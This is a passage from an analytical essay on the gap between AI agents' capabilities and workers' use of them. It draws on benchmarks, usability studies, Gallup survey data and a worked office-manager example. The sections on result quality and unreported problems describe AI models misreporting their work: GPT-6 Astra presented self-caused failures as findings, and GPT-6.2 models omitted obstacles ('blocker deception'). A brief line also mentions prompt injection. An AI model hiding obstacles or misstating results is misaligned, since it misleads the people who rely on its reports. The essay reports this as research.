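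Another problem is that test tasks come with complete instructions, which real work usually lacks. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes tasks that involve extensive unwritten knowledge, specialised company software or communication with other people. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking them.

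A defender of OpenAI's view could answer that the user is best placed to supply the missing context. An office manager who knows that the finance director wants travel costs listed separately can tell the agent so, and someone who never learns to write such instructions is underusing the tool. OpenAI also says that GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at filling ordinary gaps from context and at asking a question when the answer could change the result. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because writing the instructions and checking the result both take time.

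### How much time the test tasks would save

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated how much of the benefit remains after checking. In their simplest case, a professional gives the task to a model, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the model's work is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − model's success rate) × time by hand

The tasks used for this estimate took professionals an average of 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes. GPT-5 finished in about four and a half minutes and beat the professional 39% of the time. If the professional does the task themselves the other 61% of the time, the expected total is about 360 minutes (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404). A professional using the model would therefore finish only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone, even though the model itself was 90 times as fast.

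Better models change this result considerably. If GPT-5.5's success rate is 84.9%, with ties counted as successes, and the times involved stay the same, the professional finishes about 2.3 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would raise this only to about 3.6 times, unless checking whether the work is right also took less time.

The formula leaves out the time it takes to write the instructions and the damage from serious mistakes. Experts rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, for example because they insulted a customer or recommended fraud. But the formula also understates the benefit of using AI because it treats every losing result as thrown away, while experts most often rated these results as acceptable but weaker than the human version.

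On well-specified tasks like these, people who do not delegate may be giving up a large gain, though one far smaller than the 90-fold difference in raw speed. The same calculation also suggests why some of them hold back. It gives a figure of 0.87 for GPT-4o, an older model, meaning that trying the model first made the work slower. Someone who gave up on AI after testing a model of that generation may have been right at the time and not tried again.

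### Who gains from the argument

OpenAI sells the tools that it thinks people should use more. Its January report also promoted OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments training, products for schools and help with AI infrastructure. Microsoft, which also sells AI tools, has made a similar case. The technology news site The Decoder described the idea that models are more capable than their users as the AI industry's narrative for 2026.

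This conflict of interest is a reason to check OpenAI's evidence, and some of it holds up well. The company published how it calculated the sevenfold gap, and the first GDPval results ranked a competitor's model above its own. The Remote Labor Index, which OpenAI does not run, gives much lower scores but also shows rapid improvement.

OpenAI's leaders also place some of the responsibility on the company. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, which sets out OpenAI's plans for the year, its applications chief, Fidji Simo, wrote that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that the company had to make its models more useful through better products. If better products can close the gap, part of the problem lies in the tools.

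## The view that the tools are too hard to use

Another explanation for the adoption gap is that agents are capable enough but too hard to use. Someone who delegates a task has to choose it, describe it, supply what the agent needs and check what comes back, and a badly designed product makes each of these harder. On this view, closing the gap depends more on AI companies changing their products than on workers changing their habits.

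*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2025) makes this case in detail. The researchers watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent. Each attempted two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides for a talk, and thought aloud while working. The researchers had picked simple tasks, and participants generally completed them and rated the products well. But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, and participants had trouble at nearly every stage.

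The office manager with a month of expenses to reconcile would go through the same stages. The manager would have to notice that an agent could do the job, describe the desired result, supply the files, grant access, wait, judge the work, correct it and save the instructions for next month.

### Noticing that a task suits an agent

The manager may never think of using an agent. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, subscribers had to select "agent mode" from a drop-down menu of tools, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT agent*. The product had about four million weekly users around its launch, or 11% of the people then paying for ChatGPT, but fewer than one million within a few months. The Information got these figures from a person with knowledge of the product, who attributed the drop to people who "didn't quite know what to do" with a general-purpose agent that used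 a web browser.

The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that the agent was slow and unreliable, that it had security problems, and that some subscribers didn't know it existed. That lack of awareness could explain a low peak, but not why three million users left. Some of them had probably tried it only out of curiosity. OpenAI then turned to agents with a single purpose, such as one for researching purchases. The purpose of such an agent is clearer, but The Decoder notes that it is also more reliable, so the change of strategy doesn't show which problem had driven people away.

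### Putting the goal into words

Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, calls the next difficulty the articulation barrier. In older software, people work towards a result one command at a time. With generative AI, they have to describe the result in prose, which Nielsen argued in *The Articulation Barrier* (2023) is hard for half the population of rich countries. That argument was about literacy, so it applies less to knowledge workers, many of whom write for a living. But Nielsen points out in *Prompt Augmentation* (2025) that highly literate people can also find it hard to put their needs in writing.

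The participants in Shome and colleagues' study could write well enough, but they had trouble knowing what to write. Shome and colleagues call this uncertainty "prompt gambling". Some participants described only the first step, planning to give the rest later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote long, detailed requests to stop the agent from going astray. One said you had to "make sure that your initial prompt is perfect".

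Other participants knew what they liked but couldn't turn it into instructions. They wanted "better images" or slides that were "less text-heavy". Many preferred to pick their own flights because it was hard to spell out how they weighed air miles, stops and departure times. The office manager could have the same trouble with expense categories. A taxi to the airport might count as travel and a taxi home from a client dinner as entertainment, but the manager might not think of that rule until the agent put one in the wrong category.

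In a 2025 article, Nielsen suggests six ways for products to help, including galleries of styles and tools that build or rewrite a request. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, tested a similar idea at Microsoft Research. They had 297 knowledge workers write two professional briefs with a chatbot. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half used an interface with questions about the reader, the message and the aim, followed by suggestions for breaking the task down.

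The extra questions improved the first brief by about 0.09 points on a four-point scale, or 0.29 standard deviations. Everyone used the ordinary interface for the second brief, but those who had seen the questions still wrote slightly better briefs and gave the chatbot clearer instructions. The articulation barrier therefore depends partly on the tool's design, though the gain was small. The study tested a writing tool, not an agent, and a language model calibrated against human ratings graded the briefs.

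Although the questions helped, people who got them took 28 minutes over the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and found the AI less helpful and the work more demanding. A company that judged new features by how much users liked them might well have dropped this one.

### Supplying context and granting access

The manager also has to give the agent the card statement, the receipts and any relevant facts that nobody has written down. A participant in Shome and colleagues' study described how such facts get left out: "it doesn't think to ask, and you don't think to tell it". Another participant asked for a talk about bats and got photographs with very little text, which would have suited a speaker who already knew the subject. A third complained that the agent had planned a holiday without asking whether the room should have one bed or two.

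An agent could find some of this context itself if it had access to the right files. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* says that users can connect apps such as Gmail and Google Calendar as data sources, but that they should take extra care to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive information. A manager who wants the agent to search old emails for a missing hotel bill therefore has to decide first whether giving it access is safe enough.

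Signing in caused confusion too. Operator repeatedly prompted participants to press "Take Over" and log in to Google Slides. Some thought this meant they had to make the slides themselves. "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me," one said. Others understood the request but did not want to give the agent their account details.

People are most cautious when an agent can do something that others will see. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can handle files and send messages, and rate it on five-point scales after each task. The students trusted the agent least when the task was emailing a professor (3.10), and that was also when they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). Checking that an assignment was ready to submit had higher stakes, but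 the students could verify the answer, and their trust did not fall in the same way.

Pochampally and colleagues think trust fell because sending an email is irreversible and visible to other people. That is plausible, but only the email task involved sending something to another person, so we can't tell whether those features lowered trust or whether something else made students nervous about writing to a professor. The messages also came from a test account, and real ones might have caused more concern.

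The students also objected when the agent acted without showing them a preview, even if they rated the result a success. The researchers call this "delegation regret", which is regret over something the agent did correctly but the user would not have authorised.

Asking for approval at every step would solve this problem, but each request would interrupt the user. A better product would let the manager set different rules for different actions, so that the agent could read receipts freely but had to show every email before sending it. Pochampally and colleagues recommend controls of this kind. ChatGPT agent asked permission before "actions of consequence". This is a sensible default, but people will disagree about which actions it covers, since an email to a colleague about a missing receipt might be routine in one office and delicate in another.

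### Waiting and keeping track

Once the agent has started, the manager needs to know whether it is making progress. Some participants in Shome and colleagues' study wanted to see only the finished work, while others wanted regular updates. Both groups found the agents' logs hard to follow, because important milestones looked much the same as routine actions.

Failures were even harder to follow. Operator generally froze when it got stuck, with no error message or advice. Some participants blamed their computer's security settings or their own mistakes, and others didn't realise anything had gone wrong. Some wanted a pause or stop button. Several weren't sure whether they could send a new instruction while the agent was working, or whether doing so would make it lose its place.

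Programmers seem to have less trouble with waiting. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers of public software projects used coding agents. With Anthropic's Claude Code, used in most of the sessions, the agent's typical turn lasted about 20 seconds, and 90% of turns took less than a minute and a half. A person can't get much else done in that time but can catch a mistake quickly. By contrast, participants who watched Operator and Manus work through websites thought they could have searched much faster themselves.

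### Judging the result

When the agent finishes, the manager has to decide whether the spreadsheet and summary are right. Even regular users often get this wrong. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who used agents at least once a week and showed them recordings of an agent doing office tasks. Each recording contained an error, and participants had to say whether the agent had completed the task correctly.

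In half the sessions, participants saw a chat window with a list of completed steps, modelled on Claude Cowork, a commercial agent from Anthropic. In the other half, they could also open a diagram of what the agent had done and inspect each step's input and output data. They reached the right verdict in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat window alone and in 15 of 23 with the diagram.

| Task | Error | Right verdict, chat only | Right verdict, with diagram |
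|---|---|---|---|
| Screen three CVs | Agent treated a fictional place as part of Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Sort news articles | Instructions swapped the two destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| List books by genre | Instructions left out the sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Add new customer reviews | Agent added the old reviews as well | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when the mistake changed the structure of the work. A missing branch made it easy to see that the agent had never written to the non-fiction sheet. The diagram helped much less with the CVs, where participants had to notice that one candidate's location was not a real place.

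Many participants checked that the expected output was there without checking what it contained. One saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet and assumed the screening had worked, comparing this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". The office manager could easily make the same mistake, since a spreadsheet with forty rows for forty charges looks complete even if some categories are wrong.

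Participants who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. Those who compared sources of evidence, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23. Careful people were probably more likely to make such comparisons, so the method alone may not explain the difference.

A more serious limitation of the study is that every recording contained an error, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The diagram might have helped partly by making people more suspicious, in which case it would also have led them to reject good work. But suspicion can't explain the whole benefit, because participants with the diagram answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, compared with 57% without it.

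Sometimes the record of a task does not contain enough evidence to judge the result. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), twelve employees of a large technology company judged whether an agent had answered questions correctly. During the study, the researchers realised that "insufficient" was a reasonable verdict on several of the tasks. A user without enough evidence has to look for it elsewhere or redo some of the work.

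### Correcting the work and saving the instructions

Several participants in Shome and colleagues' study thought starting again would be quicker than asking an agent to fix its work. One asked an agent to remove a block of text from a slide and felt this took longer than creating the other seven slides. They wanted to edit the slides directly instead of describing each change.

The best evidence on how often people correct agents comes from programming. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to label user messages as "pushback" if the user corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. In Claude Code sessions, 45.7% of messages were pushback. Users also interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, so they intervened about half the time. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns.

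The pushback rate of nearly half includes cases where the agent had not failed, because a user who changed their mind about the goal also counted as correcting the agent. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user an "expert nitpicker", someone who keeps the same goal but is particular about the details. A language model rated 87.5% of sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so frequent correction often led to a satisfactory result.

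The figure is also imprecise. In tests, the model that labelled the messages agreed with human experts 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Some of the messages may not have come from people. *RealSWE* (2026) reviewed opening requests from an earlier version of the same data and found that agents or software tools had produced more than half of them. On the other hand, the data leave out sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely, so they probably understate how often agents fail.

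Developers often intervene when the agent presents a plan. Finishing a plan accounted for 0.1% of agents' actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. This suggests that people will correct an agent early if the product gives them something to correct. The office manager could also benefit from seeing a plan, perhaps more than a programmer would, because a one-page summary can't be tested the way code often can, by running it.

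After correcting the work, the manager would rather not explain it all again next month. ChatGPT agent lets people set a finished task to repeat daily, weekly or monthly. But repeating a task also repeats any mistake in the instructions, and the manager may need to change some details each time.

Wu and colleagues asked participants to repeat an earlier task with a small change, such as screening the same candidates for a different role. Participants succeeded in 13 of 23 sessions when they could copy and edit the old instructions, and in 17 of 23 when they could edit and rerun the diagram, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They took slightly longer with the diagram. Nine participants preferred it, six preferred written instructions and five said it depended on the task. The diagram was much better for finding mistakes than for reusing the work. The high failure rate with both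 methods suggests that saving the instructions removes only part of the effort.

### Usability failures and capability failures

A usability failure is one where the agent could have done the task but the person could not get it to, while a capability failure is one where the agent could not have done the task however well the person used it. One way to tell them apart is to have an expert try the same task with the same agent. If the expert succeeds, better design might have let the original user succeed too. If the expert also fails, the agent probably needs a better model or access to something it lacks.

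Two of the errors in Wu and colleagues' study are fairly easy to classify. The error in the book task was a usability failure, because the agent followed instructions that left out a sheet. A better product might have asked where the non-fiction books should go. The error in the CV task was a capability failure, because the agent accepted a fictional location even though the instructions said the candidate should be based in Europe.

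The customer reviews task is harder to classify. The instructions told the agent to "update the new reviews" to a spreadsheet that already contained some older ones. The agent read the existing reviews but then added the whole batch, including reviews that were already there. Wu and colleagues classify this as an agent error because the agent missed the requirement to add only new reviews. But "the new reviews" could also mean the whole batch that had just arrived. An expert might have got the right result by writing "add only reviews that are not already in the sheet", or the agent might still have failed to compare the two lists. Only another run with clearer instructions could show which is true.

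Operator failed in both ways with Google Slides. Sometimes it needed the participant to log in, which the participant could have done if the request had been clear. At other times a presentation website appeared to block it, possibly to keep out automated visitors, and better instructions from the participant would not have helped. Participants could not tell the two apart, so some waited when they should have acted and others looked for mistakes they had not made. With a clear error message, people would have known to try something else, even though Operator would still have been blocked.

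Most measures of how people use agents don't separate failures caused by unclear requests from failures caused by the agent's own errors. Pushback in SWE-chat, for example, includes both corrections to vague requests and reports that the agent's code did not run, so it can't show how many of these failures better design would prevent.

### Whether desktop apps increased use

Companies have moved agents from the command line, where people control a program by typing commands, to desktop apps. If awkward interfaces keep people away, this move should have increased the use of agents outside software, and use did rise. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's Codex had 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 and about 8 million by the middle of July. OpenAI said that more than a million of them used it for work other than software development. Use for such work had already been growing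 fastest earlier in the year.

But OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 in July, and use of its agents rose about 2.5 times in the following week. These figures don't show how much of the growth came from the apps rather than from the model or the publicity around it. They are also the company's own estimates, and they count users, not how much work each one delegated.

ChatGPT agent suggests that an easy interface is not enough to keep people using an agent. People could switch it on inside a chatbot they already used, without a command line, but it still lost most of its users. OpenAI's models were weaker in 2025 than in 2026, so people outside software may need both an accessible product and a reliable agent. A better test would randomly assign workers to use the same agent through either the command line or an app, then compare how much work they delegated after a few months.

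User studies are good at finding what makes agents difficult to use, but they can't show how many other workers those difficulties put off, because they recruit people who have agreed to try an agent. They are also usually small. Nielsen, in *76 Open Research Questions in AI Usability*, writes that "we know embarrassingly little about how people actually use" AI.

Nielsen also now doubts that good design is enough to get people using AI at work. Nielsen's *AI Use in the Real World* cites Bick and colleagues' finding that encouragement from employers accounts for much of the difference in AI use between the United States and Europe. This is a good reason not to blame low use entirely on the interface. But workers on both continents have access to largely the same products, so comparing them can't show how much more people would use AI if the products were easier to use.

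### Whether better models would remove the barriers

Better models should remove some of these barriers without any change to the interface. *Sidekick* (2026), a study of how agents that operate a computer should communicate with their users, reports that such agents were only about 60% accurate in 2025, even on basic tasks. Shome and colleagues tested products from that period, and a stronger model would probably get stuck less often and detect sooner that it was stuck. Coding agents have also improved. The share of agent-written code that ended up in developers' projects rose from 44.3% in the April 2026 version of SWE-chat to 59.4% in the September version, although the mix of projects and agents also changed.

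However, developers interrupted and pushed back on Claude Code at fairly stable rates from January to September 2026, even though the models improved. The rate at which the agent asked questions was also fairly stable. One possible reason is that people gave the agents more ambitious work as the models improved. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote almost all the code rose from under 20% in February to more than 50% in recent months.

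People also have to learn what a better model can do. In an experiment with image generators, summarised by MIT Sloan, people using OpenAI's DALL-E 3 wrote prompts 24% longer than people using the older DALL-E 2. About half of the improvement in their results came from the better model, and the other half from changes in their prompts. Participants without a technical background adapted too, which gives some support to the view that users will adjust without help. The researchers scored each picture by its similarity to a target image, so the split might be different for work with a less definite goal.

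Shome and colleagues accept that some barriers will shrink as models improve and people gain experience. They argue that others are part of delegation itself, because someone still has to direct and oversee the agent, step in, and recover from mistakes. Their argument is convincing for missing context, such as the finance director's wish to see travel costs separately. A better model might learn of that preference, but only if the manager had given it access to last month's summary or its developer had designed it to ask.

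The argument is weaker for judging results. If an agent made very few mistakes, the manager could reasonably check a sample of the charges instead of all of them. Permission is a different issue, because the students in Pochampally and colleagues' study wanted to see emails before they were sent, even when the emails were good. A manager who insists on this may understand the product well and have a sound reason for keeping control.

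## The view that many workers have good reasons to hold back

Someone who understands an agent and finds it easy to use may still decide not to give it any work. On this view, much of the gap between access and use exists because workers weigh the benefits of delegation against the drawbacks for themselves, such as being blamed for the agent's mistakes. If they are right about that balance, training and better interfaces will do little to change their minds.

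### What non-users say

Gallup surveyed 23,717 US employees in February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports why some employees at organisations that provided AI tools never used AI, and why others used it infrequently.

| Reason | Non-users | Infrequent users |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer to keep working the way they do now | 46% | 36% |
| Concerned about data privacy, security or compliance | 43% | 38% |
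| Ethically opposed to using AI | 43% | 25% |
| Do not believe AI can assist with their work | 39% | 22% |

The shares of non-users giving each reason add up to 171%, so many people gave more than one. Jones (2026), writing about the same data for the news site Semafor in *Why your employees aren’t using AI*, reports that employees also mentioned feeling unprepared and fearing that AI would replace them.

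The most common answer, a preference for the current way of working, is the hardest to interpret. It could be habit, which would fit OpenAI's argument that people underuse good tools, or a sensible judgement by someone whose routine works well. For example, an office manager who has reconciled expenses for ten years knows which colleagues lose receipts and which hotels bill late, and would have to write all of this down for an agent.

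Privacy concerns are almost as common among infrequent users as among non-users, so they probably don't keep many people from using AI altogether, though they may limit what people share with it. Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness are over 1.7 times as common among non-users as among infrequent users.

Some people who doubt that AI can help are surely right. Gallup's sample includes jobs that involve little writing or analysis, and Kemp notes that current generative AI affects some occupations much less than others. Other doubters may be judging AI by an older model, or by a chatbot without having considered an agent.

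A better product would not win over people with ethical objections. Some may object to how AI companies obtained their training data, and others may think a manager should write staff appraisals personally. People can disagree with them, but it would be a mistake to assume they have misunderstood the tool or lack the skill to use it.

### Whether the work is good enough

Workers who doubt the quality of AI's work can point to a recent test by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the version of the test published in October. Epoch gave AI models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do. Epoch then graded the results against a rubric listing what it would expect from an employee's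 work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came top in October, averaging 65%. Epoch published results for newer models in November. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models did meet the contractor standard in analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

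A model can score 65% on a rubric and have done less than 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues point out that it may have passed the easier items and failed the harder ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Anyone who relied on that conclusion would have been misled, however good the rest of the work was.

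According to Hong and colleagues, Epoch would have rejected or revised the AI's work on every task if a person had submitted it. Someone who has to find and fix the mistakes may save little time or none. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. Asking the model to check its own work may not help much, because Epoch found that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

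However, models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Reconciling a month of expenses is mostly clearly defined, so Epoch's results are less discouraging for the office manager than for a researcher. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that task.

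Models are also improving quickly. On *APEX Benchmarks*, a leaderboard from Mercor, the company that makes APEX-Agents, the best agent scores 75.5% on long tasks in banking, consulting and law. The best score in February was 30%, although Mercor has also released a revised version of the test. Workers who doubt the quality of an agent's work therefore have good reason to keep doing particular tasks themselves and to retry agents on them every few months, but not to avoid agents altogether.

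### Problems that an agent's report leaves out

Mistakes are easier to deal with when the agent reports that something went wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, launched in November 2026, sometimes fail to do this. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "Blocker Deception".

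Suppose the agent can't open the folder that holds the last week's receipts. If it says so, the manager can fix the problem in a minute. But if it guesses the categories from the card statement and doesn't mention the folder, the spreadsheet looks complete, and the manager may not find out until the finance director asks to see a receipt.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that some early testers also complained that the new models ended tasks too soon. OpenAI responded that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that it could still make the models better to use.

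An agent can also fail to mention a problem the user didn't know to ask about. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of agents on tax work, gives the example of Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. US homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gains from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The agent correctly answered that both dates would meet this requirement.

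But it did not mention that Anna would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. If the sale were delayed until September 2027, the five-year period would start in September 2022, and Anna would have lived there for slightly less than two of those years. An experienced adviser would probably have mentioned the deadline, because property sales are often delayed. Surge AI sells data and tests to AI developers and chose this example to promote its test, so the example doesn't show how common such omissions are.

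OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the number of obstacles its models failed to mention. Users can take similar precautions. The office manager could ask for a list of every file the agent failed to open, and compare the number of receipts with the number of charges. Neither precaution would have helped Anna, who did not know there was a deadline to ask about. Delegation is therefore riskier for people who know little about the subject than for experts, who are more likely to notice that something is missing.

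### Blame for mistakes

When an agent makes a mistake, the person who submits the work is usually responsible for it. Fortune (2026) quotes a lawyer, Bloch, who tried using AI for legal research and found that even tools built for legal work made up information. Bloch worried that lawyers who were already bad at finding relevant cases would also be bad at using AI, and that judges would sanction them for false citations. Lawyers can't avoid a sanction by blaming the software.

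Mistakes in most office work bring milder penalties, but the person who delegated the work is still responsible for them. If an expense summary is wrong, the finance director will complain to the manager whose name is on it.

Fear of blame is a better reason not to delegate to an agent than not to delegate to junior staff, which professionals have always done despite having to answer for the work. A junior colleague can remember why they made a choice, learns from being corrected, and shares some of the blame, whereas someone who delegates to an agent takes all of it. A stronger argument for delegating is that responsibility is a reason to check the work, which is often much quicker than doing it. Confirming that a cited case exists takes a few minutes, while finding the right case may take an afternoon. Fear of blame is therefore a better reason to hold back when mistakes are hard to spot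 than when they are embarrassing but easy to spot.

### Confidential data and unclear rules

The manager can leave names out of a chat message, but an agent that matches receipts has to read the whole folder. A hotel bill may reveal that a colleague was visiting a company the firm plans to buy, and a pharmacy receipt may reveal an illness. An agent that also reads emails or websites may come across text written to trick it into sending such information to an outsider, an attack known as prompt injection.

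Employers can deal with much of this by buying a business account with suitable terms, restricting which folders the agent can open and telling staff what they may share. A worker can't make these decisions for the company, so it is reasonable to wait until the employer has made them, but less reasonable to avoid AI for a task that involves nothing confidential.

If an employer has neither allowed nor forbidden agents, a worker who makes a mistake with one may be blamed for using it as well as for the mistake, even if the data is harmless. Kemp reports that among employees with access to AI tools, 68% of those who strongly agreed that their organisation had clear AI policies used AI frequently, compared with 47% of the rest. Clear rules may encourage use, but frequent users are also more likely to have read the rules, and organisations that are good at introducing AI probably write better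 ones.

The uncertainty may be part of a wider problem. *U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) reports that American employees have become less clear about what their employers expect of them in general. Harter argues that this makes communication and support from managers more important when companies introduce AI. Workers who are already unsure what their job requires have more reason to be careful with a new tool, although the decline in clarity doesn't show that AI caused it.

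### What colleagues think of people who use AI

People also worry that using AI will make them look bad, and experiments suggest that they are often right. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 4,000 participants. In the first, people imagined using either an AI tool or a conventional one for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They were less willing to tell their manager or colleagues which tool they had used.

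The second experiment tested whether these fears were justified. Participants read descriptions of employees who got help from AI, help from another source or no help. They rated the employees who used AI as lazier and less competent than the others. The employee's age, gender and occupation made little difference to the ratings.

The other two experiments showed that the penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who didn't use AI were less likely to choose a candidate who used it regularly, while managers who frequently used it tended to prefer such a candidate. In the last experiment, perceived laziness explained much of the penalty, which could disappear when AI was clearly useful for the job.

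Given these results, it is rational for some people to avoid AI, particularly if their manager rarely uses it. But the participants were judging strangers from short descriptions. Colleagues know whether someone works hard and can see the quality of the finished work, which may reduce the penalty, or increase it if they have had to fix careless AI output. The penalty should shrink as more managers use AI.

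### How hidden use distorts the figures

If people expect others to think less of them for using AI, some will use it secretly. In a hypothetical organisation of 100 people, 40 regularly use AI, ten of them secretly and only through personal accounts. The records of the organisation's own AI tool would show 30 users. If half of the secret users denied using AI in a survey, the survey would show 35.

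The survey would also count five users among its 65 non-users. If asked why they didn't use AI, those five would have to invent a reason, and saying they preferred their current way of working would be safe. Hidden use can therefore make the adoption gap look wider than it is and the stated reasons less reliable. The effect is probably smaller in a survey by an outside organisation such as Gallup than in one by the employer, since workers have less to lose by telling the truth.

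Some employers create the opposite problem by rewarding AI use. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) presents Amazon's attempt to rank AI use by tokens as a cautionary example. Workers who want a high place on such a ranking can give AI pointless tasks. Cawley's *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (2026) reports that, according to executives, AI use now matters in appraisals, which gives workers a reason to exaggerate how much they use it.

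Hidden use probably distorts figures for chatbots more than for agents. Anyone can type a question into a chatbot on their phone, but an agent that reconciles expenses needs access to the company's files, and the company may have to approve the connection. Hidden use is therefore probably not the main reason the figures for delegation are low.

### Fear of becoming redundant

Delegating a task well can make the person who used to do it easier to replace. Once the manager has saved instructions that include the office's unwritten rules, the employer has knowledge that only the manager had before, and a colleague could run the instructions next month. If expenses are a large part of the manager's job, it may be sensible for the manager to keep those rules unwritten.

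But one worker's refusal to use agents offers little protection. If agents can do the work, the employer may learn this from another department or a competitor, and a worker who has never used one may then be the first to lose their job. Holding back protects jobs better if everyone in an occupation does it, but each person can gain by using agents and looking more productive. Fear of losing one's job is a stronger reason to hold back when the task depends on knowledge that few people have, and when the employer has a record of cutting staff after introducing new software.

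### When the worker and the employer want different things

A choice can be right for the worker and wrong for the employer, because they often share the benefits and burdens unequally. Suppose the office manager takes four hours a month to reconcile the expenses by hand, and an hour and a half with an agent, including the instructions and the checking. At $40 an hour, the two and a half hours saved are worth $100. The employer fills that time with other work, so the manager still works the same hours for the same pay.

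Using the agent also adds a 2% chance each month of a serious error that the manager misses. Such an error would cost the employer $1,000. The manager would lose a bonus and some standing with the finance director, which together are worth $2,000 to the manager.

| Expected monthly effect of delegating | Employer | Office manager |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the time saved | +$100 | $0 |
| Cost of the added risk | −$20 | −$40 |
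| Total | +$80 | −$40 |

The manager is right to refuse, even though delegating would leave the two of them $40 better off in total. Teaching the manager to write better instructions could at most remove the risk, and the manager would still gain nothing by delegating.

A different split of the time saved would solve the problem. Keeping one hour, worth $40, would cover the manager's risk, and the employer would still gain as long as the manager kept less than two hours. The employer could also promise not to penalise an error if the manager had carried out agreed checks, though the manager would then need at least a small share of the time saved as an incentive.

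The numbers are invented, but some evidence suggests that senior people keep more of the benefit. Cawley reports that bosses say AI has shortened their working day, while most other workers disagree. Lazer and colleagues found that the time people say they save rises steeply with seniority. At organisations that provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use AI frequently, compared with 46% of employees without management duties. Kemp attributes this difference partly to leaders doing more desk work, but leaders also have more control over how they use the time they save.

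Delegation can also be a good choice for the worker but a bad one for the employer. Suppose the manager secretly uploads the expenses to an agent on a personal account, finishes early and spends the afternoon at home. The manager keeps all the time saved, while the employer suffers most of the harm if confidential receipts leak.

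## The view that the rest of the work limits the gain

On this view, delegation speeds up individual tasks but adds little to what an organisation produces, because review, approval and coordination stay as slow as they were. Suppose the office manager and the employer agree on how to share the benefits, and the agent does the job well, cutting the manager's time on the monthly reconciliation from four hours to an hour and a half. The finance director may still approve the figures on almost the same day as before, because most of the month-end process is spent waiting for people.

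In an invented example, a colleague takes two working days to find a missing hotel bill, and the director takes two and a half days to approve the summary. At eight hours a day, that is 36 hours of waiting, and four hours of work bring the total to 40. The agent cuts the work to 1.5 hours, which reduces the total by 6%, to 37.5 hours. Even an agent that needed no instructions or checking would leave the 36 hours of waiting. Finding the bill and approving the summary are bottlenecks, meaning stages that stay slow and so limit the output of the whole process.

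The manager has saved two and a half hours, but the employer's gain depends on how the manager uses them. Spending an hour chasing receipts earlier in the month might bring the approval forward by a day, while spending it polishing a summary that the director barely reads adds almost nothing. The bottleneck argument is therefore mainly about why large gains in speed can produce small gains in value. It may also explain some of the adoption gap, since people have less reason to learn a new tool if nobody gets the result sooner.

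### What happened when factories switched to electricity

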